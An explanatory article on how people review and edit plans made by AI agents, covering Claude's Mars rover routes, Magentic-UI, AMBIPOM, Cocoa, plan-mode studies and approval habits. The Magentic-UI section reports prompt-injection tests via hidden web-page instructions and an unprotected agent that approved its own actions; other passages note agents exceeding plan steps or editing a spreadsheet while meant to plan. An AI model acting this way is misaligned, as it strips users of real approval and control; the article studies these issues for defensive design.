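Perseverance's self-driving software chose the exact path between waypoints. It assesses the terrain at the level of individual wheels and compares possible routes, according to Mars Daily. Engineers can restrict it to "keep-in zones", which appear as boxes around the route on NASA's map. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternatives the software considered during the second drive, to help drivers understand why it chose its path.

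This software was already doing most of the driving. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the autonomous share above 90%, although its breakdown by driving mode gives only about 75% for the mode that steers around obstacles. In June 2025, six months before Claude's drives, Perseverance covered 411.7 metres in one sol, 403 of them in that mode. The December drives were therefore unusual in that Claude chose the waypoints, not in their length or in how much the rover steered itself.

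The rover's software also makes the drives a weaker test of Claude. If a waypoint led towards a rock, the rover could steer around it and still complete the route. But the software can't plan very far ahead, so a badly chosen route could take the rover into a dead end or soft sand. The two successes show that Claude could produce a usable route with expert help, but they give little idea of how often it would make a serious mistake. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reported how Claude's routes compared with ones that human drivers drew for the same ground.

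### The estimate of halved planning time

According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan routes. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in a favourable figure. The estimate is a forecast, not a measurement from the two drives, and JPL's announcement doesn't include it. A fair measurement would include the time engineers spent preparing material for Claude and checking its routes.

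The estimate is plausible because reviewing a route is often quicker than drawing one, but it applies only to route planning. If that took two hours of a 6.5-hour shift, halving it would save one hour, or about 15% of the shift, and less if other staff were still working on their parts of the plan. Even a modest saving would help the rover's robotic operations team. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that budget cuts allowed JPL to replace only 40% of them.

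No third drive planned by Claude was publicly known by early December 2026. The paper by Maimone and colleagues covers the period of the first two drives but doesn't discuss Claude's part in them. In August 2026 Loupia, in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, reported that NASA was testing a new AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. This suggests that the work continued but doesn't establish that the tool had planned another drive. By October Perseverance had driven more than 45 km in total, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), so the two December drives made up about 1% of that distance.

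### A timetable and a route

It would be easy to describe Claude as MAPGEN's successor, but the two did different jobs.

| | MAPGEN | Claude in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Which activities fit into the sol, and when? | Where should the rover drive? |
| Starting material | Requests, priorities, flight rules and time limits | Orbital images, slope data and the engineers' guidance |
| Result | A timetable of hundreds of activities or more | A path with waypoints, and the drive commands |
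| Safeguards | The program enforced timing rules during planning and editing | A simulation and engineers checked the proposed route |
| When staff changed something | The program moved other activities to keep the timing valid | The engineers adjusted the route themselves |

MAPGEN's network guaranteed that a plan met every timing constraint in its model. Claude's method offered no such guarantee, so the safety of the route depended on the checks that followed. However, MAPGEN could not have used timing constraints to identify which ground looked sandy.

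Route changes also stay more local than changes to MAPGEN's timetable, where moving one activity could shift dozens of others. If a route runs through waypoints A, B, C and D, moving B alters only the segments from A to B and from B to C. A longer route can still affect the timetable by leaving less time for pictures after the drive, but COCPIT, Copilot and the onboard planner handle that.

Like *plan all*, the MAPGEN command that staff rarely used because they couldn't easily explain the result, Claude produced nearly a whole plan before people edited it. But a route of a few hundred metres is much easier to check than a timetable with hundreds of linked activities. A driver can compare the route with pictures of the ground and see where it goes wrong, even without knowing why Claude chose each waypoint.

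## Interfaces for editing a language-model agent's plan

JPL's engineers checked Claude's route with a rover simulator and years of driving experience. Most users of language-model agents have neither, so researchers have built interfaces that let ordinary users read and change an agent's plan. Microsoft's Magentic-UI shows the plan as a list of steps, AMBIPOM as a graph, and Cocoa as bullet points in a document.

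### How an agent writes and follows a plan

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by scanning the text for requests to use a tool, such as a web browser, running the tool and adding the result to the model's next input. The plan is usually also text, which the model writes at the start and receives again as it works through the steps.

The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes its plan to a file with seven sections, including the files to change, the steps, the risks and how to check the result. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments. The agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) stores its plan outside the conversation, and the program that runs the agent inserts the current version of the plan before every call to the model.

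In co-planning, the user and the agent agree on a plan before the agent acts. Developers quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) put effort into co-planning because they wanted less code to review and repair later. It is less clear whether this effort helps. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) names the effect of plan files on the finished software as the most pressing open question.

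### Magentic-UI's plan editor

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype for tasks on the web. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns each step to a specialised agent or to the user. Among the specialised agents, WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads and converts files.

Each step consists of an agent's name, a title and a description in ordinary language. Writing the plan as a computer program would have allowed more complicated plans but made them harder for users to read.

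If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks about it first. Otherwise it shows a draft in the plan editor, where the user can rewrite, add, delete and reorder steps, or type a message describing the change. The Orchestrator then updates the plan based on the edits, and the user can edit it again. The agents start work only when the user accepts the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work. She corrects the booking link and the pick-up point. The wording of the plan below is invented.

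| Step | Agent | Draft | After the employee's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WebSurfer | Search for the shuttle's booking page | Open the booking page on the company intranet |
| 2 | WebSurfer | Select a shuttle for tomorrow morning | Select a shuttle for tomorrow morning from the library stop |
| 3 | WebSurfer | Choose a seat and book it | Choose a seat and book it |

The draft was reasonable, but the Orchestrator had no information about where she wanted to get on. Seeing a definite proposal prompted her to supply the missing facts, as the early drafts did in TRAINS-95.

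### From the accepted plan to a booked seat

Once the employee accepts the plan, the Orchestrator repeats a short loop. In each round it assesses progress on the current step, then does the following:

1. If the plan no longer works, for example because a website is down, it writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it.
2. If the step is complete, it moves to the next one, or writes a final answer if none remain.
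3. It sends the next instruction to an agent and waits for the result.

In the example, WebSurfer opens the booking page, finds the shuttle and picks a seat. The employee is watching the browser in the Magentic-UI window and would prefer another seat. She clicks on the page, which pauses the agent and gives her control. She then changes the seat and lets the agent continue. At the payment page, the agent stops so that she can enter her card details and approve the booking. Afterwards she can check the record of its actions to see whether it booked the right shuttle.

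Handing control back and forth like this is called co-tasking, and either side can start it. To limit interruptions, the designers instructed the Orchestrator to turn to the user only for clarification, or for help after the other agents had failed. They settled on this instruction through informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. Horvitz's calendar program decided whether to ask by comparing the expected value of asking with that of acting, whereas Magentic-UI relies on a language model's interpretation of a paragraph of instructions.

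Risky actions go through a separate check called an action guard. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. The effect of a click depends on the button, so a language model decides for each click whether to ask for approval, with instructions to ask when unsure.

The Microsoft team tested these protections with 24 attacks, such as web pages containing hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded in the normal configuration. In a version without the protections, the team got the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, which shows that requiring a user's approval is useful only if the agent can't give that approval itself.

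An accepted plan also determines less of an agent's behavior than it appears to. A step such as "choose a seat and book it" can involve dozens of clicks, and an agent can change its approach within the step without consulting the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more than the step described.

When the task is finished, the user can ask Magentic-UI to write a reusable plan from the record of what happened. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* says that recalling a saved plan can be about three times faster than generating a new one. But a saved plan has no separate place for reasons, and the old deployment plans in ForMAT had the same problem. If the employee chose the library stop because of roadworks at her usual one, the saved plan may still include the library stop after the roadworks have ended.

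### What the simulated users showed

To measure the value of a user's help, Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and some programming. A language model simulated the user, commenting on the plan, helping when asked, and giving its own answer if the agents produced none. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than the best current ones.

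| Who helped the agents | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A simulated user running on o4-mini, a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| A simulated user running on GPT-4o, with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The increases are large for so few requests, but they probably overstate the benefit of collaboration. The second simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, or about 29, while the total improvement was about 35 tasks. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of the 29 answers were correct, but if most were, much of the improvement came from the simulated user answering the question. The solution plans usually contained the answer, and the simulated user also revealed it in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves.

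One result suggests that replacing the agents' model could have helped about as much as adding the first simulated user. Magentic-UI's agents solved 42.5% of a different set of GAIA questions when they ran on o4-mini without a user, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. That would be true of an attentive user who knows the answer. A simulated user reads every plan, replies immediately and never gets tired or does something else while the agents work. Simulation can't show whether a person would notice a bad step, or whether noticing it would be worth the person's time. One of the main reasons for planning with people was also that they discover preferences when they see a draft, and a simulated user has no preferences of its own to discover.

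### Twelve people with three tasks at once

The team also observed 12 people for an hour each. None had used Magentic-UI, but most had recently used another agent. They supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money.

The participants gave the system an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100. Nine of the 12 found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. Their main complaint was that it was slow.

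Many participants edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add a personal preference. Changing it later was less reliable. Ten participants tried to change part of the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success, and three were disappointed that Magentic-UI hadn't taken their changes into account. Four wanted to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there.

People also checked the results unevenly. One reviewed the code and every screenshot. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was enough. A third accepted the aquarium prices despite seeing that they didn't come from the official website.

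The study gives a good idea of what frustrates people, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether editing the plan led to better results. The researchers also didn't measure whether Magentic-UI saved anyone time.

### A plan as a graph in AMBIPOM

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype built to study how people edit plans. It displays a plan as a graph to show which results each step uses, which a list of steps doesn't show. Each box is a step with an assigned agent, inputs and outputs, and each arrow links an output to a later step that needs it. In a plan to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, for instance, arrows would run from the chapter counts to the step that averages them.

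The researchers classify edits along three dimensions:

- Mode: the user changes the graph directly or gives an instruction in words.
- Scope: the edit applies to the whole plan or to a selected part.
- Level: the edit is a small operation, such as deleting an arrow, or a larger one, such as merging several steps.

The Harry Potter plan can illustrate the main combinations.

| Type of edit | Example | Who changes the plan |
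|---|---|---|
| Small direct edit | Connect a missing chapter count to the averaging step | The user |
| Large direct edit | Split "find the chapter counts" into one step per book | The user, or the model at the click of a button |
| Instruction for the whole plan | "Count only the first five books" | The model, which rewrites the whole plan |
| Instruction for a selected part | "Check each count against a second website" | The model, which rewrites only the selected steps |

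When the user selects part of the plan and gives an instruction about it, the model receives only those steps and their connections to the rest of the plan. The new version must take the same inputs and produce the same outputs so that the program can put it back in place; otherwise, the edit fails.

### More ways to edit, but no better plans

He and colleagues tested AMBIPOM with 13 people from one research laboratory, all frequent users of language models. Each participant received eight questions, each with a draft plan that could contain errors, and had to repair the plan and find the answer. They used the full system for four questions and, for the other four, a basic version that allowed only small direct edits and instructions for the whole plan.

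The extra tools didn't improve the results. Participants answered 71% of questions correctly with the basic version (37 of 52) and 63% with the full one (33 of 52). They took just over eight minutes per question with either. The four-answer gap is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, but the researchers had expected them to help.

Participants did find the full system less tiring, rating the mental effort of direct editing at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the basic version. They particularly liked having the model split or merge steps. Nobody chose manual editing as their favourite method, but participants kept using it for small repairs because they knew exactly what it would do. One participant compared asking the model to rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

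When participants edited a plan in words, they usually told the model exactly what to change, such as which step to split. They did this in 169 of 178 messages, and in the other nine they described a problem and left the solution to the model. The participants were thus doing much of the planning themselves.

Ten of the 13 participants usually inspected the plan before running it, while the others ran it early to see what went wrong. Both groups checked less carefully as they got tired, and later in the session they often accepted answers that merely looked plausible. Fatigue is unsurprising in sessions of up to 171 minutes, but real work can be tiring too. Easier editing may therefore do little to improve quality if the user still has to find every mistake.

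### What the model did to steps that nobody had selected

He and colleagues also tested the planning model, GPT-4o, without human participants. They started with 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 broken ones. They then gave the model an instruction for repairing each broken plan and compared its result with the original.

They measured stability, the share of steps outside the target area that stayed the same. They also estimated how many more changes would turn the graph into the correct plan. The table gives the averages for four kinds of repair.

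| Repair | Other steps unchanged after a whole-plan rewrite | Changes still needed after a whole-plan rewrite | Changes still needed after rewriting only the selected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 99.1% | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| Correct a step's description | 98.1% | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Assign a different agent | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Merge parallel steps | 97.3% | 0.38 | 1.76 |

When the model rewrote the whole plan, it altered up to 2.7% of the steps it should have left alone, depending on the repair. At a rate of 2%, a plan with ten such steps would have an unwanted change in roughly one of every five rewrites, and the user would have to compare the two versions to find it. The test instructions identified the exact steps to change, so vaguer instructions might lead to more unwanted changes.

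When the model rewrote only the selected part, the other steps stayed the same because the program did not let the model change them. But the repairs were worse. On arithmetic problems, 84% of plans produced the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan, compared with 55% when it rewrote only the selected part. The gap was widest for merging parallel steps (76% versus 2%) and almost as wide for adding a missing step (86% versus 13%).

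Part of the reason was that the model couldn't see the rest of the plan. Showing it the whole plan while it rewrote the selected part raised the success rate for missing steps from 13% to 38%. When the model could also change the connections to the other steps, the rate fell to 21%.

The researchers then collected 51 faulty plans that a weaker model had produced by accident. A stronger model played the user, deciding what to select and what to say. Rewriting the whole plan fixed about 20 of the 51, and rewriting only a selected part fixed one. Real faults often affected several parts of a plan, and the simulated user had trouble selecting the right part.

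He et al. cite MAPGEN as a precedent for AMBIPOM's design goals, and both systems are meant to limit the effects of an edit. Unlike MAPGEN, AMBIPOM leaves the other steps as they are during targeted rewriting, even when the repair requires changing them.

### Sharing the steps in Cocoa

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets a person take over part of the agent's plan. It is designed for researchers, who often keep questions and to-do lists in a project document. A researcher highlights a question in the document, and the agent proposes a few plans for answering it. The chosen plan appears in the document as a bulleted list, which she can edit like any other text.

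In Cocoa, a switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or to the researcher. For example, the agent might list relevant topics, the researcher might add papers she already knows, and the agent might search for similar ones. Cocoa pauses when it reaches one of her steps. She can run the steps one at a time or all together, and correct the result of any step before the next one uses it.

An edit can make later steps meaningless. Suppose one step finds papers and the next looks for similar papers. If the researcher changes the first step so that it finds authors, the second has no papers to start from. Cocoa detects this and replaces the later steps with new ones. This happened 14 times in the main study, in which participants completed 86 steps.

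The study compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same GPT-4o agent and the same tools for searching scientific papers. Sixteen researchers tried both systems on questions from their own projects, spending about 25 minutes on each system.

| Measure | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Useful (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
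| Share of the session spent reading results | 54.1% | 33.6% |

Nobody rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat, and the difference in ratings was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005). Cocoa therefore gave people a stronger sense of control, but the differences in ease of use and usefulness weren't significant. The chat had no editable plan. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell which of Cocoa's features helped, since the benefit might have come from running one step at a time.

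Participants edited about a third of the steps and reassigned 17%. Most gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven participants later used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, running experiments and developing the main idea. A short test may therefore be a poor way to learn how people would share work with an agent in their jobs.

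### Edits that the older systems had

All three systems let the user take the task initiative whenever she wants it. They differ more in what the agent may do unprompted.

| System | When the agent takes the initiative | What the user sees | Edits it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | It asks questions, requests approval and proposes a new plan when the old one fails | A list of steps with a progress bar, and the agent's browser | Parallel steps, and alternative versions of a plan |
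| AMBIPOM | It drafts the first plan, then changes it only on request | A graph of steps, with the results and a log for each | Alternative versions of a plan |
| Cocoa | It proposes plans, replaces later steps after an edit and reports failures | A list showing who does each step, and the results | Alternative versions of a plan once work has begun |

TRIPS could keep alternative plans side by side, and some of Cocoa's users wanted something similar. When Cocoa replaced the later steps of a plan, they sometimes wished to keep the old ones, whose results could still be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch, though they note that a linear document doesn't suit branching well.

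None of the three records a step's permitted times, so a user can't drag a step to a later hour and have the rest of the plan adjust, as MAPGEN's users could. They also lack a separate record of which goal each step serves. TRAINS-96 and TRIPS used such a record to work out what a correction should change. Magentic-UI and Cocoa instead rely on a language model to detect when an edit has made another step unsuitable. This saves people from having to describe the subject to the program beforehand. The Rochester team wrote special methods for routes between cities, whereas Magentic-UI's users could order a pizza and collect recipes with the same program.

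PLOVER (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, restores some of the missing edits. Its agent operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen. A correction can change only the steps still to come. The revised plan appears beside the current one with the differences marked, and the user decides whether to accept it. PLOVER also keeps a branching history of the versions the user has approved.

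In a test of 38 difficult tasks, PLOVER working alone fell short on 26. The researchers ran those 26 again with a person correcting the plan about twice per task, and 23 went better, including 17 that succeeded completely. The person was the paper's first author, so the test shows how much an expert can help, and an ordinary user might help much less. Some tasks might also have gone better on a second attempt without help. The researchers had chosen all 38 because another agent set-up had failed on them, yet PLOVER completed 12 alone at the first try.

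## What people do when an agent shows them its plan

Designers who put a plan on the screen hope that users will catch mistakes before the agent acts on them. For this to work, users must be able to see the plan, read it, and find its faults. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because a user can approve a plan without reading it, or read every line and still miss the mistake.

### An experiment with 248 people

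In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) report an experiment with 248 people, many more than took part in the studies of Magentic-UI, AMBIPOM and Cocoa. Each participant handled six everyday errands with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60:

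- No involvement: the agent wrote the plan and carried it out alone.
- Planning only: participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the agent started.
- Execution only: the agent followed its own draft, but participants approved, corrected or replaced each action.
- Both: participants could edit the plan and then supervise the actions.

Participants in a pilot study had rated three of the errands as riskier: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair. The agent's draft plans for all three had faults, while its drafts for the other three were correct. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of risk from that of a faulty plan.

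The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole request with all the necessary details. They also checked whether the agent reached the right result. Ranges for edited plans in the table cover the two groups who could edit.

| Errand | Draft plan | Edited plan | Right result: no involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
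| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

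Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, a statistically significant difference. The differences in average results were not significant, so the 56% for full involvement is no real improvement on the 54% for none. But these averages combine opposite effects on different errands.

### When an edit repaired a plan and when it did harm

The currency task was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent turned each main step of a plan into one action, and its draft put both transactions under one main step, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. People could fix this by splitting the step in two. The interface had a button for this, and the tutorial had explained the rule, but only 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result.

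The draft plan for the television repair ended with a step to send the user the reservation number. The agent had no action for sending messages, so it submitted the repair request a second time. To prevent this, participants needed to delete a step that looked sensible.

In both cases, the plan included everything in the request. To notice the fault, a person also had to work out what the agent would do at each step. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step during editing, which would have shown the single currency transaction.

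The alarm errand shows the opposite effect. The draft plan correctly set an alarm for 7:30 on weekdays, cancelled Thursday's and added one for 8:00 on Thursday evening. The agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own, but 75% of the time when participants could edit the plan but not the actions. The researchers don't describe the individual harmful edits, but deletions may explain the drop. Across all the errands, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some found the plans too detailed, and some wished for an undo button. Deleting a step also removed everything beneath it, so a participant who deleted a line about "alarm information" could have removed the time the agent needed.

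A plan that already scores 5 can't improve, so whether editing is worthwhile depends partly on how many drafts have faults. Without supervision of the actions, editing raised the success rate by 10 percentage points for the currency plan and lowered it by 20 for the alarm plan. If every faulty draft were like the currency plan and every correct one like the alarm plan, editing would raise the overall success rate only when more than two thirds of drafts were faulty. With supervision, the gain was 13 points and the loss 7, so the threshold would drop to about a third. This calculation is rough and uses the two errands with the clearest effects, but it shows why editing could become less useful for correcting errors as agents write better plans.

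The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Participants who supervised the actions could correct the choice, but this raised the success rate only from 6% to 23%.

The participants carried out tasks set by someone else, each with a fixed correct answer, so like Magentic-UI's simulated users, they had no preferences of their own to discover.

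### Why people trusted plans that didn't work

Before the agent carried out a plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The two groups that couldn't edit the plans trusted the three faulty drafts about as often as the three correct ones. The published figures work out to 87% in both cases.

Some of that trust was reasonable. The credit card plan left out a search for the full card number, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. That plan never worked unless someone edited it, yet 80–89% of the people who had to use it unedited trusted it.

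The researchers attribute this to how plausible the drafts looked. The drafts were neatly numbered, followed a logical order and repeated most of the details of the request. In human work, those features usually show that somebody has thought about the problem, but a language model can produce them whether or not the plan will work. They are also what a reader notices first. One participant, who found planning hard, mostly kept the drafts because "they looked fine".

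People who edited a plan were no better at telling good plans from bad ones, and on the alarm errand they were significantly worse. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical of the plan, as programmers become when they look for errors in code. Editing did make people less confident in the plan, but it didn't help them direct that doubt at the bad plans. Supervising the actions also made no significant difference to how well people judged the results.

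Taking part in planning also raised people's ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the agent's actions raised their ratings of effort. Participants with more experience of language models trusted the agent more but got no better results.

### Plan mode in coding agents and spreadsheets

By 2026, reviewing a plan had become a standard part of programming with an agent. Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline all have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the existing code, proposes a plan and waits for the programmer to approve it or ask for changes. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Cursor ask questions on multiple-choice cards that the user has to answer. Cursor and VS Code keep the plan visible, but most of the popular tools don't let users edit its steps in place.

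Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a plan mode for Excel that later became part of the company's product. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads the spreadsheet, which it can't change at this stage.
2. If the request is ambiguous, it asks questions. It doesn't repeat any that the user skips, but makes an assumption and states it in the plan.
3. It writes a plan of no more than seven steps, each one sentence long.
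4. The user edits the steps directly or asks for changes in the chat.
5. When the user clicks a button, a separate agent carries out the whole plan or only the steps up to a chosen point.

The team first used one agent for both jobs, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They then gave the planning agent no editing tools, which is a firmer safeguard than an instruction to wait.

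Developers give practical reasons for reviewing plans. One quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks for a plan without code because a vague request could otherwise lead the agent to do a lot of unwanted, expensive work. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that a well-structured plan let them stop watching the agent, in one case for days. If people watch less after approving a plan, they have fewer chances to catch a fault they missed in it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that developers don't always know beforehand how much guidance an agent will need.

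### People liked the plan editor but rarely used it

Kumar and colleagues tested their plan mode with 24 spreadsheet users in February 2026, using a much stronger model than the one in the 248-person experiment. Each person did one task with plan mode and a similar one with an ordinary agent that started work at once. The tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday, depended on personal taste, so these participants did have preferences to express.

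Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, but 14 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Participants generally preferred plan mode, although the finished spreadsheets were similar and nearly everyone was satisfied with both. They spent longer on each task with plan mode (10.4 minutes against 8.8) but needed fewer rounds of correction afterwards.

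The agent's questions drew out more new requirements than its plans did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and 37% of the new requirements they expressed came from those answers, while only 7% came after they saw a plan. With the ordinary agent, 35% came after they saw the spreadsheet. The TRAINS-95 team had argued that people find it easier to react to a definite proposal, and these results fit that idea if the proposal is something the user can judge at a glance. A route on a map or a finished budget meets that condition, but a list of steps for making a budget may not.

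The study was small, and participants received a longer introduction to plan mode than to the ordinary agent. Nine people who tended to give several requirements at the start enjoyed the ordinary agent more, so plan mode may mainly help users who find it hard to say what they want all at once.

### Approvals and interruptions in daily use

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action, such as running a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day's work, mostly for routine commands, so it isn't surprising that they click through them. Plans appear less often, and each one determines more of what the agent will do.

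The 39% is close to the share of spreadsheet users who changed their first plan (ten of 24, or 42%), but it is a share of plans, not of users. A programmer who rejects two versions of a plan and accepts the third has rejected two plans out of three. Anthropic doesn't say why users rejected plans. Some may have found a mistake, while others may have changed their minds or thought of something to add.

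Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience, though it covers actions rather than plans. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one user message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

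Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a user who approves every action can object then, so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who disliked the tool probably gave it up long before their 750th session.

Users' reasons for interrupting show more clearly what they noticed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the users wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude also stopped on its own, most often (35%) to offer a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users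 interrupted it.

People still keep most of the task initiative while planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute each important decision in about 400,000 sessions to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This resembles the fixed division of subtasks in Allen's scheme, although nobody set it in advance.

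Knowing the subject seems to help when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success that could be confirmed from the records, compared with 4% of those with novices. But the classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude, which may explain some of the difference.

### Military students who stopped asking

People can choose not to consult an agent that responds only when asked. In the 2024–25 academic year, the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language-model tool during four planning exercises. The students built the plans themselves and could ask the model for help. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that the students used it mostly in mission analysis, the early step of working out what the problem involves. They used it less in later steps,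 when they developed and compared courses of action.

Chapa and Cantu, a member of the college's faculty and a graduate, suggest several reasons:

- The model was most obviously useful for producing many ideas, and later steps were more about organising and choosing between them.
- Students consulted it mainly about subjects they didn't know. An artillery officer was keener to use it when he had to plan supplies. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own specialty and often found its answers redundant.
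- Many students had little practice with such tools and became frustrated when they couldn't get anything useful out of them.
- When questions came up, students turned to one another.

The few who kept using the model in later steps reported better answers, but they may have been the most skilled users or had the most suitable questions. Chapa and Cantu drew on surveys and the supplier's usage records but give no figures, so it is impossible to say how far use fell or whether the stage of planning mattered more than the students' expertise.

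The last reason on the list is probably the hardest to remove with a better model. A team that has argued its way to a plan knows why the plan looks the way it does, and someone who joins late has to catch up. Chapa and Cantu propose fixed checkpoints, such as when the team compares options, at which the team must consider the model's output. That would keep the model in use, but people can come to treat a compulsory step as a formality.

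### Seeing the plan, reading it and finding its faults

The evidence supports the claim that users can see the agent's plan, at least as a list of intended steps, since current tools display one and wait for the user to respond. But the list may be a poor guide to what the agent will do, as the currency errand showed.

There is also good evidence that many users read plans at least some of the time. Of the 121 people who could edit plans in the 248-person experiment, 104 changed at least one, which is hard to do without reading part of it. The rejections in Claude Code are further evidence. Approvals are much harder to interpret, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong and a user who doesn't look at all press the same button. None of these studies measured how long people spent reading a plan or which parts they looked at.

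There is little evidence that users reliably find the faults in a plan, and the best direct test suggests that they don't. Programmers who know their own code may do much better than people recruited online to run errands for a stranger. But nobody has published how many of the plans programmers reject are faulty, or how many faulty plans they approve.

Research on related kinds of checking gives little reason to assume that users catch most of the mistakes in a plan. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in a language model's answers to everyday questions. Participants caught so few of the factual errors, which they had to check against supporting material, that the main study used only answers that broke one of the user's stated requirements. A plan can contain both kinds of mistake. A user can notice that a travel plan exceeds her budget by comparing it with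 her own request, but she has to look up whether a museum is closed on Mondays.

Practice may not solve the problem. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust. However, the agents received updates during those months and may have begun to write better code, which could also explain these changes. The rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, which is evidence against that explanation. But without a measure of code quality, the study can't show whether the reviewers had become careless or had learned that the agents needed less checking.

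## Keeping an edited plan valid when a language model wrote it

Users often miss faults in a plan, and every edit can introduce new ones. A constraint planner such as MAPGEN stores the rules that the plan must satisfy and enforces them after each edit. A prose plan usually contains only the results of those rules, such as "14:00, boat trip". When the user changes a step, the language model has to infer what else must change, sometimes from rules that the plan doesn't state.

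### Moving lunch in a five-step trip

Suppose a model has planned a day at the coast. The steps have a fixed order and fixed durations, and boats and trains leave every 15 minutes. The user already has a ticket for the 9:00 train. The boat trip must start at least an hour after lunch ends, because the user gets seasick, and the train home must leave by 17:00. The user then moves lunch from 12:00 to 12:45.

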